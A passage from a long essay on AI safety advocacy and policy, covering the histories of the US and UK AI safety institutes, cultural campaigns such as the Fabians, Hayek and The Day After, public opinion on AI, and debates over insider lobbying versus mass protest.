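Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and tell ministers what they found, and archivists would preserve information for later generations. Posterity impact statements would require lawmakers to set out a bill's likely effects on future people, much as environmental impact statements do for a dam or a road. A futures assembly of randomly chosen citizens would hear from experts and make recommendations on behalf of future generations. The most ambitious proposal is a separate house of the legislature to represent them.

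Ireland's experience is some encouragement for a futures assembly. A citizens' assembly there recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. But its members were discussing a law they would live under themselves, and the public could have rejected their advice. People who are not yet born can't take part in a futures assembly or reject its advice.

The same difficulty affects the legislative house much more seriously. Future people can't dismiss representatives who serve them badly, as voters can, so the house would answer either to nobody or to whoever chose its members. Choosing members at random would make the house harder for a party to control. Part of their pay could also depend on how a later assembly judges their decisions, though a 70-year-old member may not care about a verdict thirty years away. Defenders can point out that democracies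 already give power to unelected judges, but judges apply laws that elected people wrote, while members of this house would have to work out for themselves what their constituents wanted.

People trying to act for future generations would often disagree about what would benefit those generations. The Newport motorway might have left them with better transport and more jobs, or with more pollution and a damaged wetland, and the inspector and the commissioner both had arguments about the long term. Focusing only on catastrophes reduces this disagreement, because hardly anyone thinks future people would want an engineered pandemic. But people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to prevent it.

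Voters may also trust a government less if it gives special seats to another group while their own problems go unsolved. That is an argument for changing ordinary institutions to produce better long-term policy. Impact statements and research institutes do this without giving anyone a veto.

### AI safety institutes since 2023

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The British one grew out of a government taskforce set up that April. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. Neither the British nor the American institute can force a company to hand over a model.

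#### The American centre

The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a new mandate with an emphasis on American competitiveness, voluntary standards and threats from foreign AI. The centre kept testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

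The centre lost more in 2026 through decisions about staff and publication. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that his successor left after three months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and that the centre's tests had little influence when the government blocked two Anthropic models. The centre still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but no one was required to act on their advice.

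By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House wanted the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

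Congress could give the centre a firmer legal basis. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish it in law and raise its annual funding from $10 million to $20 million. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says the centre needs closer to $100 million. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

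A rival bill would give the strongest powers to the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the agency examine powerful models before release. Each review would have to finish within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and developers could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The agency has money, secure facilities and long-standing support in Congress, so the reviews would probably be safer from budget cuts there, but the public might learn less about the results.

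#### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would stop working on bias and free speech.

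The institute has fared much better than its American counterpart. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a promise of another £120 million in October 2026. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it with finding several weaknesses in their models.

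| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million, before the new money | $10 million |
| Position in government | Part of the science department | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Power to demand models | None | None |
| Public reports on models | Continue | Stopped in June 2026 |

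But the British institute depends on American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that law would be harder to enforce against an American company that had not yet released the model anywhere.

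The government has resisted giving the institute such powers. When an MP asked about them in July 2025, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Parliament itself has only loose control over the institute. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting.

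The institute kept warning about loss of control after its name changed. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it was highly uncertain about this. It judged that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

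Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a role that could also win the institute more defenders. Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for paying customers, already employs about 12,500 people. The institute could help set the requirements these firms must meet, and its free testing software could become their standard tool. The firms would then have a commercial reason to oppose the institute's closure. But they might also prefer rules that create plenty of testing work to rules that delay their customers' products. The American centre has fewer such allies. One is OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but the centre tests OpenAI's models.

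## Magazines, books, films and public opinion

Most voters have probably never heard of Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, so a government that closed either would lose few votes. Movements try to win wider support through **cultural platforms**, the magazines, books, films, broadcasts and online channels that carry their ideas to people outside the movement.

A platform can affect policy in three ways. It can keep a movement's members in touch, so that they know each other and the current arguments when a chance to change policy comes. It can persuade writers and teachers, some of whose readers and students will hold office twenty years later. Or it can reach the public directly, so that politicians think the subject can win them votes.

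### Fabian publishing

The Fabian Society published its first tract, *Why Are the Many Poor?*, in 1884 and had issued more than 170 by 1915, most of them cheap pamphlets on a single subject. *Facts for Socialists* (1887) took its figures on income and land from official statistics and respected economists, so members could quote authorities that hecklers already accepted. From 1891 the society reported its lectures and campaigns to members in a monthly bulletin, *Fabian News*.

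*Fabian Essays in Socialism* (1889) reached many more outsiders. Bernard Shaw edited it from lectures by seven members, who presented socialism as an extension of what Parliament and city councils already did. The first 1,000 copies sold out in about a month, and cheap editions took sales past 20,000 within about two years. The society had roughly 150 members when the book came out and more than 600 by 1893. Some of the new members would have joined anyway, because the London dock strike of 1889 had just made labour a national topic.

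Beatrice and Sidney Webb founded the *New Statesman*, a weekly magazine, in 1913. Shaw and a few other wealthy supporters put up £5,000, and the Webbs signed up more than 2,000 subscribers in advance, many of them Fabians. The magazine lost money for years. Under Kingsley Martin, who edited it from 1931 to 1960, its circulation rose from about 14,000 to about 80,000. It kept Fabians in touch with each other, and its readers included many teachers, journalists and Labour politicians, who could pass the ideas on.

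But when most of a movement reads the same magazine, an editor's mistakes spread widely. In 1937 Martin refused to print George Orwell's account of communists suppressing other left-wing groups in Spain, because he thought it would damage the republican side in the civil war.

### *The Road to Serfdom* in Reader's Digest

Friedrich Hayek wanted to persuade writers and teachers, whom he called "professional secondhand dealers in ideas", but *The Road to Serfdom* reached millions of other people first. Three American publishers turned the book down before the University of Chicago Press printed 2,000 copies in September 1944. The journalist Henry Hazlitt praised it on the front page of the *New York Times Book Review*, and the press quickly ordered more. In April 1945 *Reader's Digest*, which sold more than eight million copies a month, opened its issue with a version of about twenty pages.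 The Book-of-the-Month Club then distributed around a million reprints.

The shortened version of Hayek's book left out much of its argument. The full book accepted a guaranteed minimum income and state help with insurance against sickness, but many American admirers took it as an attack on nearly everything governments do. Hayek later said its popularity had damaged his reputation among economists.

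The book had little immediate effect on voters, at least in Britain. In June 1945 Winston Churchill warned in a radio broadcast that a socialist government would need some form of Gestapo. Clement Attlee dismissed this as a second-hand version of Hayek's theories, and Labour won the election by a landslide.

The Digest edition mattered more because of one reader, Antony Fisher, who later founded the Institute of Economic Affairs. This suggests another reason to seek a large audience, since nobody can predict which reader will devote a fortune or a career to the cause. But this kind of success is almost impossible to plan, and a funder who judged the edition by the 1945 election would have called it a failure.

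### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) puts the audience at nearly 39 million households. Viewer estimates range from over 80 million to about 100 million people, or more than a third of the population.

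Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons had never had such an opportunity, and they prepared for it thoroughly. Overpeck (2012) describes in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* how they obtained advance copies, wrote discussion guides and organised viewing parties. Members of one doctors' group appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Another activist boasted that ABC was doing $7 million worth of advertising for the cause.

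ABC also had its own interests to protect. It cut a planned four-hour series to a film of about two hours and kept its advertisers' names secret so that conservatives could not put pressure on them. The film-makers removed a reference to the American missiles about to be deployed in West Germany, and no character expresses an opinion on nuclear weapons. As a result, the film showed what a nuclear war would be like but not which policy would prevent one. Immediately afterwards, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who presented the film as an argument for existing government policy.

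*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports on telephone surveys of random national samples, taken before and after the broadcast on the same evening. Views on nuclear war and weapons did not change. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whom the campaigners opposed. Messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups showed no sign of a new mass movement.

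Another survey did find changes. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more and felt differently about surviving one. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, probably because they had heard about the controversy. A study that only compared viewers with non-viewers would have missed these shared changes.

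The film came too late to change many minds. According to Powell's master's thesis, fear of nuclear war had peaked in 1982. In polls that year, as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one.

Overpeck finds that the film had no noticeable effect on Reagan's policy at the time, though Reagan wrote that it left him "greatly depressed" and some people believe its real effect was on him. Reagan kept to the plan to place missiles in Europe and sped up research on shooting down Soviet ones. In 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, but by then he also had a new Soviet leader to negotiate with, Mikhail Gorbachev, so the film was at most one influence among several.

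*Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series with the opposite politics, had no more success. It showed Soviet troops occupying the United States under a United Nations flag. EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, reports a survey by William Adams, who had also worked on the telephone study of *The Day After*. In his sample, 49 per cent thought the United Nations was doing a good job before the series, and 50 per cent thought so afterwards.

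### Soap operas in Brazil and carbon offsets in America

Surveys taken just before and after a broadcast can't detect slow changes. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied an audience over two decades. The average number of children per Brazilian woman fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of limiting births. During those years, the television network Globo and its evening soap operas spread across the country. In 115 of the soap operas, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

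Globo reached different areas in different years, partly because governments gave broadcasting licences to political allies. La Ferrara and colleagues could therefore compare births in areas that had the signal with births in areas that did not yet have it. They found that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6 per cent of the average, which is about the same effect as two more years of schooling. The effect was larger for poorer women and for those over 25, and there was no significant effect on younger women, so women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

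Births began to fall only after Globo arrived in an area, and its presence in neighbouring areas made no difference. This makes it less likely that the fall was caused by some other change that reached the same places at the same time. The programmes seem to have mattered more than television in general. Parents within reach of the signal more often named children after soap opera characters, while a rival network that imported its shows had no significant effect on births. La Ferrara and colleagues kept the main finding in the version they published in 2012.

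This is the best evidence that stories can change how people live, but the conditions were unusually favourable. People watched almost every night for years, the characters lived much as viewers did or hoped to, and couples could act on what they saw without waiting for a law.

A single documentary had a much shorter effect. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) studied *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film in which former vice president Al Gore explains climate change. It used a list of the 1,389 American postal areas where cinemas showed the film and records of 12,902 purchases of carbon offsets from one supplier. An offset is a payment, typically about $100, towards projects that reduce emissions. In June and July 2006, purchases within ten miles of a postal area where the film was showing rose by 50 per cent relative to purchases further away.

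By the third month the gap had returned to normal. Viewers may still have been interested, since most offsets covered a whole year and most of the film's audience had already seen it by then. But Jacobsen found little evidence that buyers renewed their offsets a year later.

The increase was also small in absolute terms. At the average rate of sales for the whole period, 50 per cent more purchases for two months is about 450 offsets, worth about $47,000, while Americans were spending $20 million on tickets. Other suppliers' sales may have risen too, and some viewers may have done something else, such as insulating a house, which Jacobsen's data would not include.

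### Why changed attitudes seldom change votes

The effects of political advertising fade even faster. In 2006 Alan Gerber and three other political scientists persuaded the governor of Texas to let them randomise the timing and quantity of about $2 million of his television advertising. The advertisements moved many voters towards him, but most of the effect had gone within a week or so. Such effects fade as people go back to their usual news and friends and the other side replies. The Brazilian soap operas avoided this problem by repeating the same picture of family life every evening, which a book or film cannot do.

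Viewers also judge a film by what they already believe. Overpeck describes two families whom a news programme interviewed about *The Day After*. The family that supported a nuclear freeze thought the film would wake people up, and the family that supported deterrence called it propaganda.

A story may change what people think is normal more easily than it changes their personal beliefs. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year to a radio drama about reconciliation or to one about health. The reconciliation drama hardly changed listeners' personal beliefs, but it did change their view of how people around them behaved and should behave. That can help a movement, because people may state a belief openly once they learn that others share it.

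Even lasting public agreement may not affect an election, because voters have to choose between whole parties. Reagan won 59 per cent of the vote in 1984. If 80 per cent of voters still favoured a nuclear freeze, at least 66 per cent of his voters disagreed with him about it. A politician can safely ignore a large majority's view on an issue if those voters care more about the economy.

### Books, films and videos about AI

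Books about AI risk have so far most clearly influenced people in or close to the industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy them, became a bestseller. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. An influential reader who is persuaded that a technology is dangerous may decide to build it first, hoping to do so more safely.

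*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a race between American and Chinese AI developers. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other a small group of people keeps control of it. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it, and a video based on it has had several million views. When it came out, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely than 2027. A date in a title makes a story memorable, but if 2027 passes without the events described, opponents will quote the title and omit the stated uncertainty.

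Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Transformer describes the book and its tour as a sharp change for people who had long treated public persuasion as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices in Berkeley.

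The most prominent documentary on the subject is *The AI Doc*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, which premiered at the Sundance film festival in January 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, interviews people who expect disaster and the heads of AI companies. It would be hard to measure such a film's effect as Jacobsen did, because a worried viewer has no obvious purchase to make soon afterwards, such as a carbon offset.

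Viewing of online video is easier to measure. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimates that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about two hours of viewing. Mox had a reason to present this figure favourably, because it was promoting a three-month programme for twenty video makers. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, trains people for eight weeks to explain AI risks on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

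The estimate draws on work by Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who multiplied viewing time by ratings for the quality of the audience and for the accuracy and relevance of the message. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts those ratings as useful but argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act.

*The Day After* supports that objection. If 100 million people watched the two-hour film, which cost $7 million, each dollar bought about 29 hours of viewing, or about nine hours at today's prices. The adjusted figure is more than four times Mox's, yet support for a freeze did not change. A better test of a video would compare how many viewers and similar non-viewers later applied for a job in the field, gave money or wrote to a legislator. Online platforms could run such a test cheaply by showing a video to a random half of an audience.

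### What the public thinks about AI

Many Americans already worry about AI. In a survey of about 5,000 adults in June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In spring 2026, Transformer reported an NBC News poll in which people viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

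People can worry about AI without worrying much about catastrophe. In a 2025 poll by the campaign group Seismic, which Transformer also cites, existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, while jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. Women were more than twice as concerned as men, though few women work on the technical side of AI safety.

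Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and through 2025 hardly any named AI. Those answers predate the Hugging Face break-in and the arguments over slowing AI down, so the figure may well be higher now. Even so, the four in five Americans who want AI safety rules could be like the majority who favoured a nuclear freeze but voted on other issues.

John Sherman, a former television producer who began campaigning after reading a magazine article by Yudkowsky, thinks campaigners should start from what already worries people, such as their children or a new data centre nearby. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on those worries will drop catastrophic risk altogether and damage the experts' credibility. Something like this happened to Hayek, whose American readers embraced a simpler argument than the one he had made. But if the public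 already ranks a risk last among its concerns, campaigners who mention nothing else may have no audience.

### Do alarming stories limit choices or make people give up?

Critics of these books and videos think that frightening people has its own dangers. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that dramatic accounts of AI reduce the range of policies governments consider. They compared a text from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute that warns of extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen that celebrates faster technology, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute that concentrates on harm to marginalised people. In their view, each kind of story treats the future as largely settled, and stories about extinction lead towards central control by experts and away from democratic debate and present problems.

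This interpretation is based on what the texts imply, not on evidence of what readers or legislators did after reading them. It also fits the texts imperfectly, because the institute that warns of extinction wants governments to create an "off switch", which would be pointless if the outcome were settled. The Distributed AI Research Institute also believes people can refuse a harmful system.

The thalidomide scandal gives the objection more support, since the alarm helped only the part of Senator Kefauver's plan that dealt with drug testing. In AI policy, though, legislators have not settled on one answer. American proposals range from incident reports to a ban, and the European Union's AI Act deals largely with present harms. No one can know what else legislators might have considered if the public had been less alarmed.

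Evidence on fatalism is mixed. After *The Day After* aired, the people Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed were less confident that they could help prevent a nuclear war. They also thought survival less likely and less desirable. But they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

Stating an intention to an interviewer is easy, and the lack of a new movement suggests that many people did not follow through. The film also did not cause the despair that psychiatrists had feared. Helpline organisers had expected many distressed callers, but few people called.

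In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on health warnings and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. Most concerned things one person can do alone, such as giving up smoking or getting vaccinated.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Only governments can bring that about, so readers who accept the argument also need something smaller they can do themselves, such as asking a candidate about a particular bill. Sherman told Transformer that the job is less to convince people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

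## Quiet influence, mass protest and backlash

Reformers have long disagreed about how much they need the public. An **insider strategy** means advising people in power, as the Fabians did. An **outsider strategy** means organising enough of the public that politicians are afraid to refuse reform.

### What each approach gains and risks

Insiders can ask for exactly what they want. An official who trusts an adviser may accept a technical clause that nobody would march for, and opponents may not notice it until it is law. But a rule the public has never heard of has few defenders. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, insiders had tangible successes with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. Donald Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office, and the EU has since postponed parts of the act. Insiders at AI companies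 also risk contributing to what critics call safetywashing, in which a company cites its safety research as proof of responsibility while continuing to build more powerful models.

Pressure from outside can change what a politician thinks is safe. Andreas Madestam and three other economists measured this using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Places that stayed dry had bigger rallies. In the 2010 elections they also cast more Republican votes than similar places where it had rained, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Rain doesn't depend on a place's politics, so the rallies probably caused the difference. But the Tea Party also had rich donors, friendly television coverage and a major party ready to adopt its cause, which most new movements lack.

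Campaigners who rely on crowds lose some control over their demands, because these have to be short enough for a placard. They can also offend officials whose cooperation insiders need, as the Fabians did in 1893 when they attacked the Liberal ministers they had been advising.

Mass protest and quiet influence help each other when protesters create demand for a law and others have a draft ready. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee had been working on air pollution since 1963, and by the end of 1970 Congress had passed a much stricter Clean Air Act.

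### The radical flank effect

Movements rarely control their most extreme supporters, who can raise or lower support for the moderates. This is called the **radical flank effect**. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied it in the 1980s using the financial accounts of American civil rights organisations. Donations to the moderate organisations rose sharply in the 1960s as more militant groups appeared. Donors may have given to the moderates because they preferred them to the militants, but news coverage of the moderates' own campaigns may also have increased donations.

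Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and about another group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical. The moderate group won more support when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. Participants always read the same description of the moderate group, but they saw it as less extreme and identified with it more when the other group used radical tactics.

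The participants read a short text that clearly separated the two groups, but outside a laboratory, opponents try to make the groups look like one. Radicals can also lose support through the tactics that get them attention. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading that its members had blocked a road or vandalised something.

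Surveys around real protests give similar results, though they are harder to interpret. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protests.

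Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, gave Transformer another example, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics and the group itself said it had failed, but moderate organisations then made progress on the same issue. Gas prices were also soaring, which would have made insulation a political issue anyway.

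Violent protest is riskier. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that white voters near peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved towards the Republicans. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 shifted 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of the white vote to the Republicans, which was probably enough to elect Richard Nixon. This need not contradict the experiments, since a person comparing two activist groups may prefer the calmer one, while a voter afraid of disorder may turn to a politician who opposes both.

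AI campaigners have already had to deal with this problem. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the authorities accuse a 20-year-old man of throwing an incendiary device. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the accused man had posted in an online forum, open to anyone, run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not a formal member. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that it was "not unusual" for such movements to produce a radical flank.

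### The 3.5 per cent figure

Activists often claim that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population joins it. The claim comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part at its peak.

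All these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. A government facing such a campaign needs soldiers, police and officials to obey it, and they may refuse, for example when ordered to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. A legislature doesn't need this kind of obedience to ignore a demand for AI rules, and its members can wait for the protests to end.

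The 3.5 per cent figure also describes past campaigns, so it can't show that reaching that level causes a win. Few campaigns reached it, and those that did probably already had much wider sympathy. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and points out that most successful campaigns won with fewer people.

American protests over the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 show how poorly the figure transfers to ordinary legislation. Polls suggested that 15 to 26 million people, roughly 5 to 8 per cent of the population, took part over several weeks. Many states and cities changed their policing rules, but the main federal bill never passed the Senate.

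AI protests fall far short of 3.5 per cent of the population, which in Britain would be about 2.4 million people. According to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), hundreds marched to Downing Street with PauseAI's British branch that November, after more than 300 had joined a march past AI companies' London offices in February. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) put the crowd at about two dozen. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

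### Publicity before scientific standing

A small movement can also harm itself by becoming famous too early. Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy suggest that this happened to cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, introduced cryonics to the public in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Enthusiasts froze their first patient in 1967, long before they had any experimental evidence that a frozen person could be revived. In 1979 it emerged that nine bodies had thawed in a vault in a California cemetery. Scientists who froze cells and tissue for medical purposes did not want the public to confuse their work with cryonics. In 1982 their professional body, the Society for Cryobiology, gave itself the power to expel any member who promoted it. A young scientist who was curious about cryonics then had to weigh that interest against the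 risk to their career.

The engineer Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build objects atom by atom, and warned that self-copying machines might consume the living world. He published a full technical account six years later. When the American government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, the chemists and materials scientists who stood to receive the money had good reason to distance themselves from Drexler. Richard Smalley, a chemist with a Nobel Prize, argued that the machines were impossible and accused Drexler of scaring children. The government went on to spend billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but very little of it on the kind Drexler had proposed.

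Neither field had convinced many scientists on the merits, so being more polite might not have saved either one. AI safety is in a stronger position, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, share its main concern. But campaigners still need the cooperation of people who work in AI, and could lose it by treating them all as villains.

### How American environmentalism became partisan

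American environmentalists lost the Republican Party's support despite having plenty of scientific support. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, signed a major law against acid rain in 1990. In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), a report for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger finds that American environmentalism is now unusually partisan compared with other issues, with other countries and with its own past. He traces the change mainly to the early 1990s and does not think it was inevitable.

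By then, environmental groups had allied themselves closely with the Democrats, particularly Al Gore. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels to reduce both the budget deficit and pollution. Manufacturers and energy companies paid for a campaign against it. The House passed the tax by 219 votes to 213, without a single Republican vote, but the Senate replaced it with a small increase in petrol tax. The Democrats lost the House in 1994, and some of them blamed the loss on having voted for an energy tax that never became law.

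In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. That December the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted developing countries, but it never submitted the treaty to the Senate. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after that autumn's public debate about the treaty. Average opinion barely changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans widened.

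It is hard to say how much of this environmentalists could have prevented. The parties were drifting apart on many subjects, and oil and coal companies would have fought expensive limits whoever proposed them. Heninger's comparison with other issues suggests that general polarisation does not fully explain the split. Closer ties with Republicans would have made it harder for oil companies to win over the entire party, even if the companies themselves remained opposed.

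### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that AI safety is badly suited to mass politics. Popular movements need a demand that stays the same for years, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, their demand would now be unworkable. They would also struggle to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits when the numbers justify it.

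A supporter of protest could reply that protesters don't have to draft the law. The petitioners of 1792 wanted an end to the slave trade and left the details to Parliament. An AI movement could similarly demand a regulator that can revise its own technical limits. This reply works only if insiders have agreed on a proposal, and AI campaigners don't yet have one for slowing development.

Leicht also fears that more popular causes would capture a large movement, because most of its members would care more about jobs, the environment or big companies. PauseAI US says it welcomes such people, provided they support its proposed pause. Rogers thinks technical experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects.

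Campaigns can also be suspected of astroturfing, or manufacturing the appearance of grassroots support. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. Politicians treat 5,000 angry callers as a sign of what millions think, but the calls would be much weaker evidence if a foundation had paid to organise the callers.

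His last objection concerns radical flanks. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as separate, but doubts that anyone would if the same donors paid for both. The experiments support him, since they tested only clearly distinct groups.

Supporters of a mass movement argue that quiet expert advocacy is too weak. Social Change Lab's report, which Transformer quotes, describes most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Companies can outspend any group of experts, and a new government can undo what experts have won. Supporters of protest also cite California's SB 1047, which was vetoed even after its sponsors had made repeated concessions. They conclude that modest demands do not end industry opposition, so campaigners might as well make larger ones and build the public support to back them.

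California passed SB 53 without a mass movement, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Supporters of quiet influence can cite it as evidence that legislation doesn't need mass protest, while supporters of protest can point out that SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047.

Some campaigners want to build a broad coalition of unions, churches and people fighting local data centres. One started in Pittsburgh in 2026 with a university effective altruism group, two unions of about 1,000 members each and a student branch of the Democratic Party. Unions have members, money and organising experience, which AI safety groups lack. Rogers says the climate movement kept a similar mix of groups together because they all wanted to limit warming. Film writers and people who fear extinction do not yet share an aim like that. They may also disagree on the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who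 now works in AI, cites arguments over how much water data centres use. A coalition that includes one party's student branch but not the other's also risks repeating what Heninger describes.

Leicht would rather see many narrow groups, each speaking for people it can plausibly represent. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Narrow groups are harder to capture, and a scandal in one does less damage to the others. But they may have little reason to work on catastrophic risk, which is the risk this advocacy is ultimately meant to reduce.

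Leicht was writing in 2025, before data centres became a major election issue. AI safety groups now have less say in whether a popular movement against AI will exist, but they still have to decide whether to join it and on what terms.

### The AI super PACs

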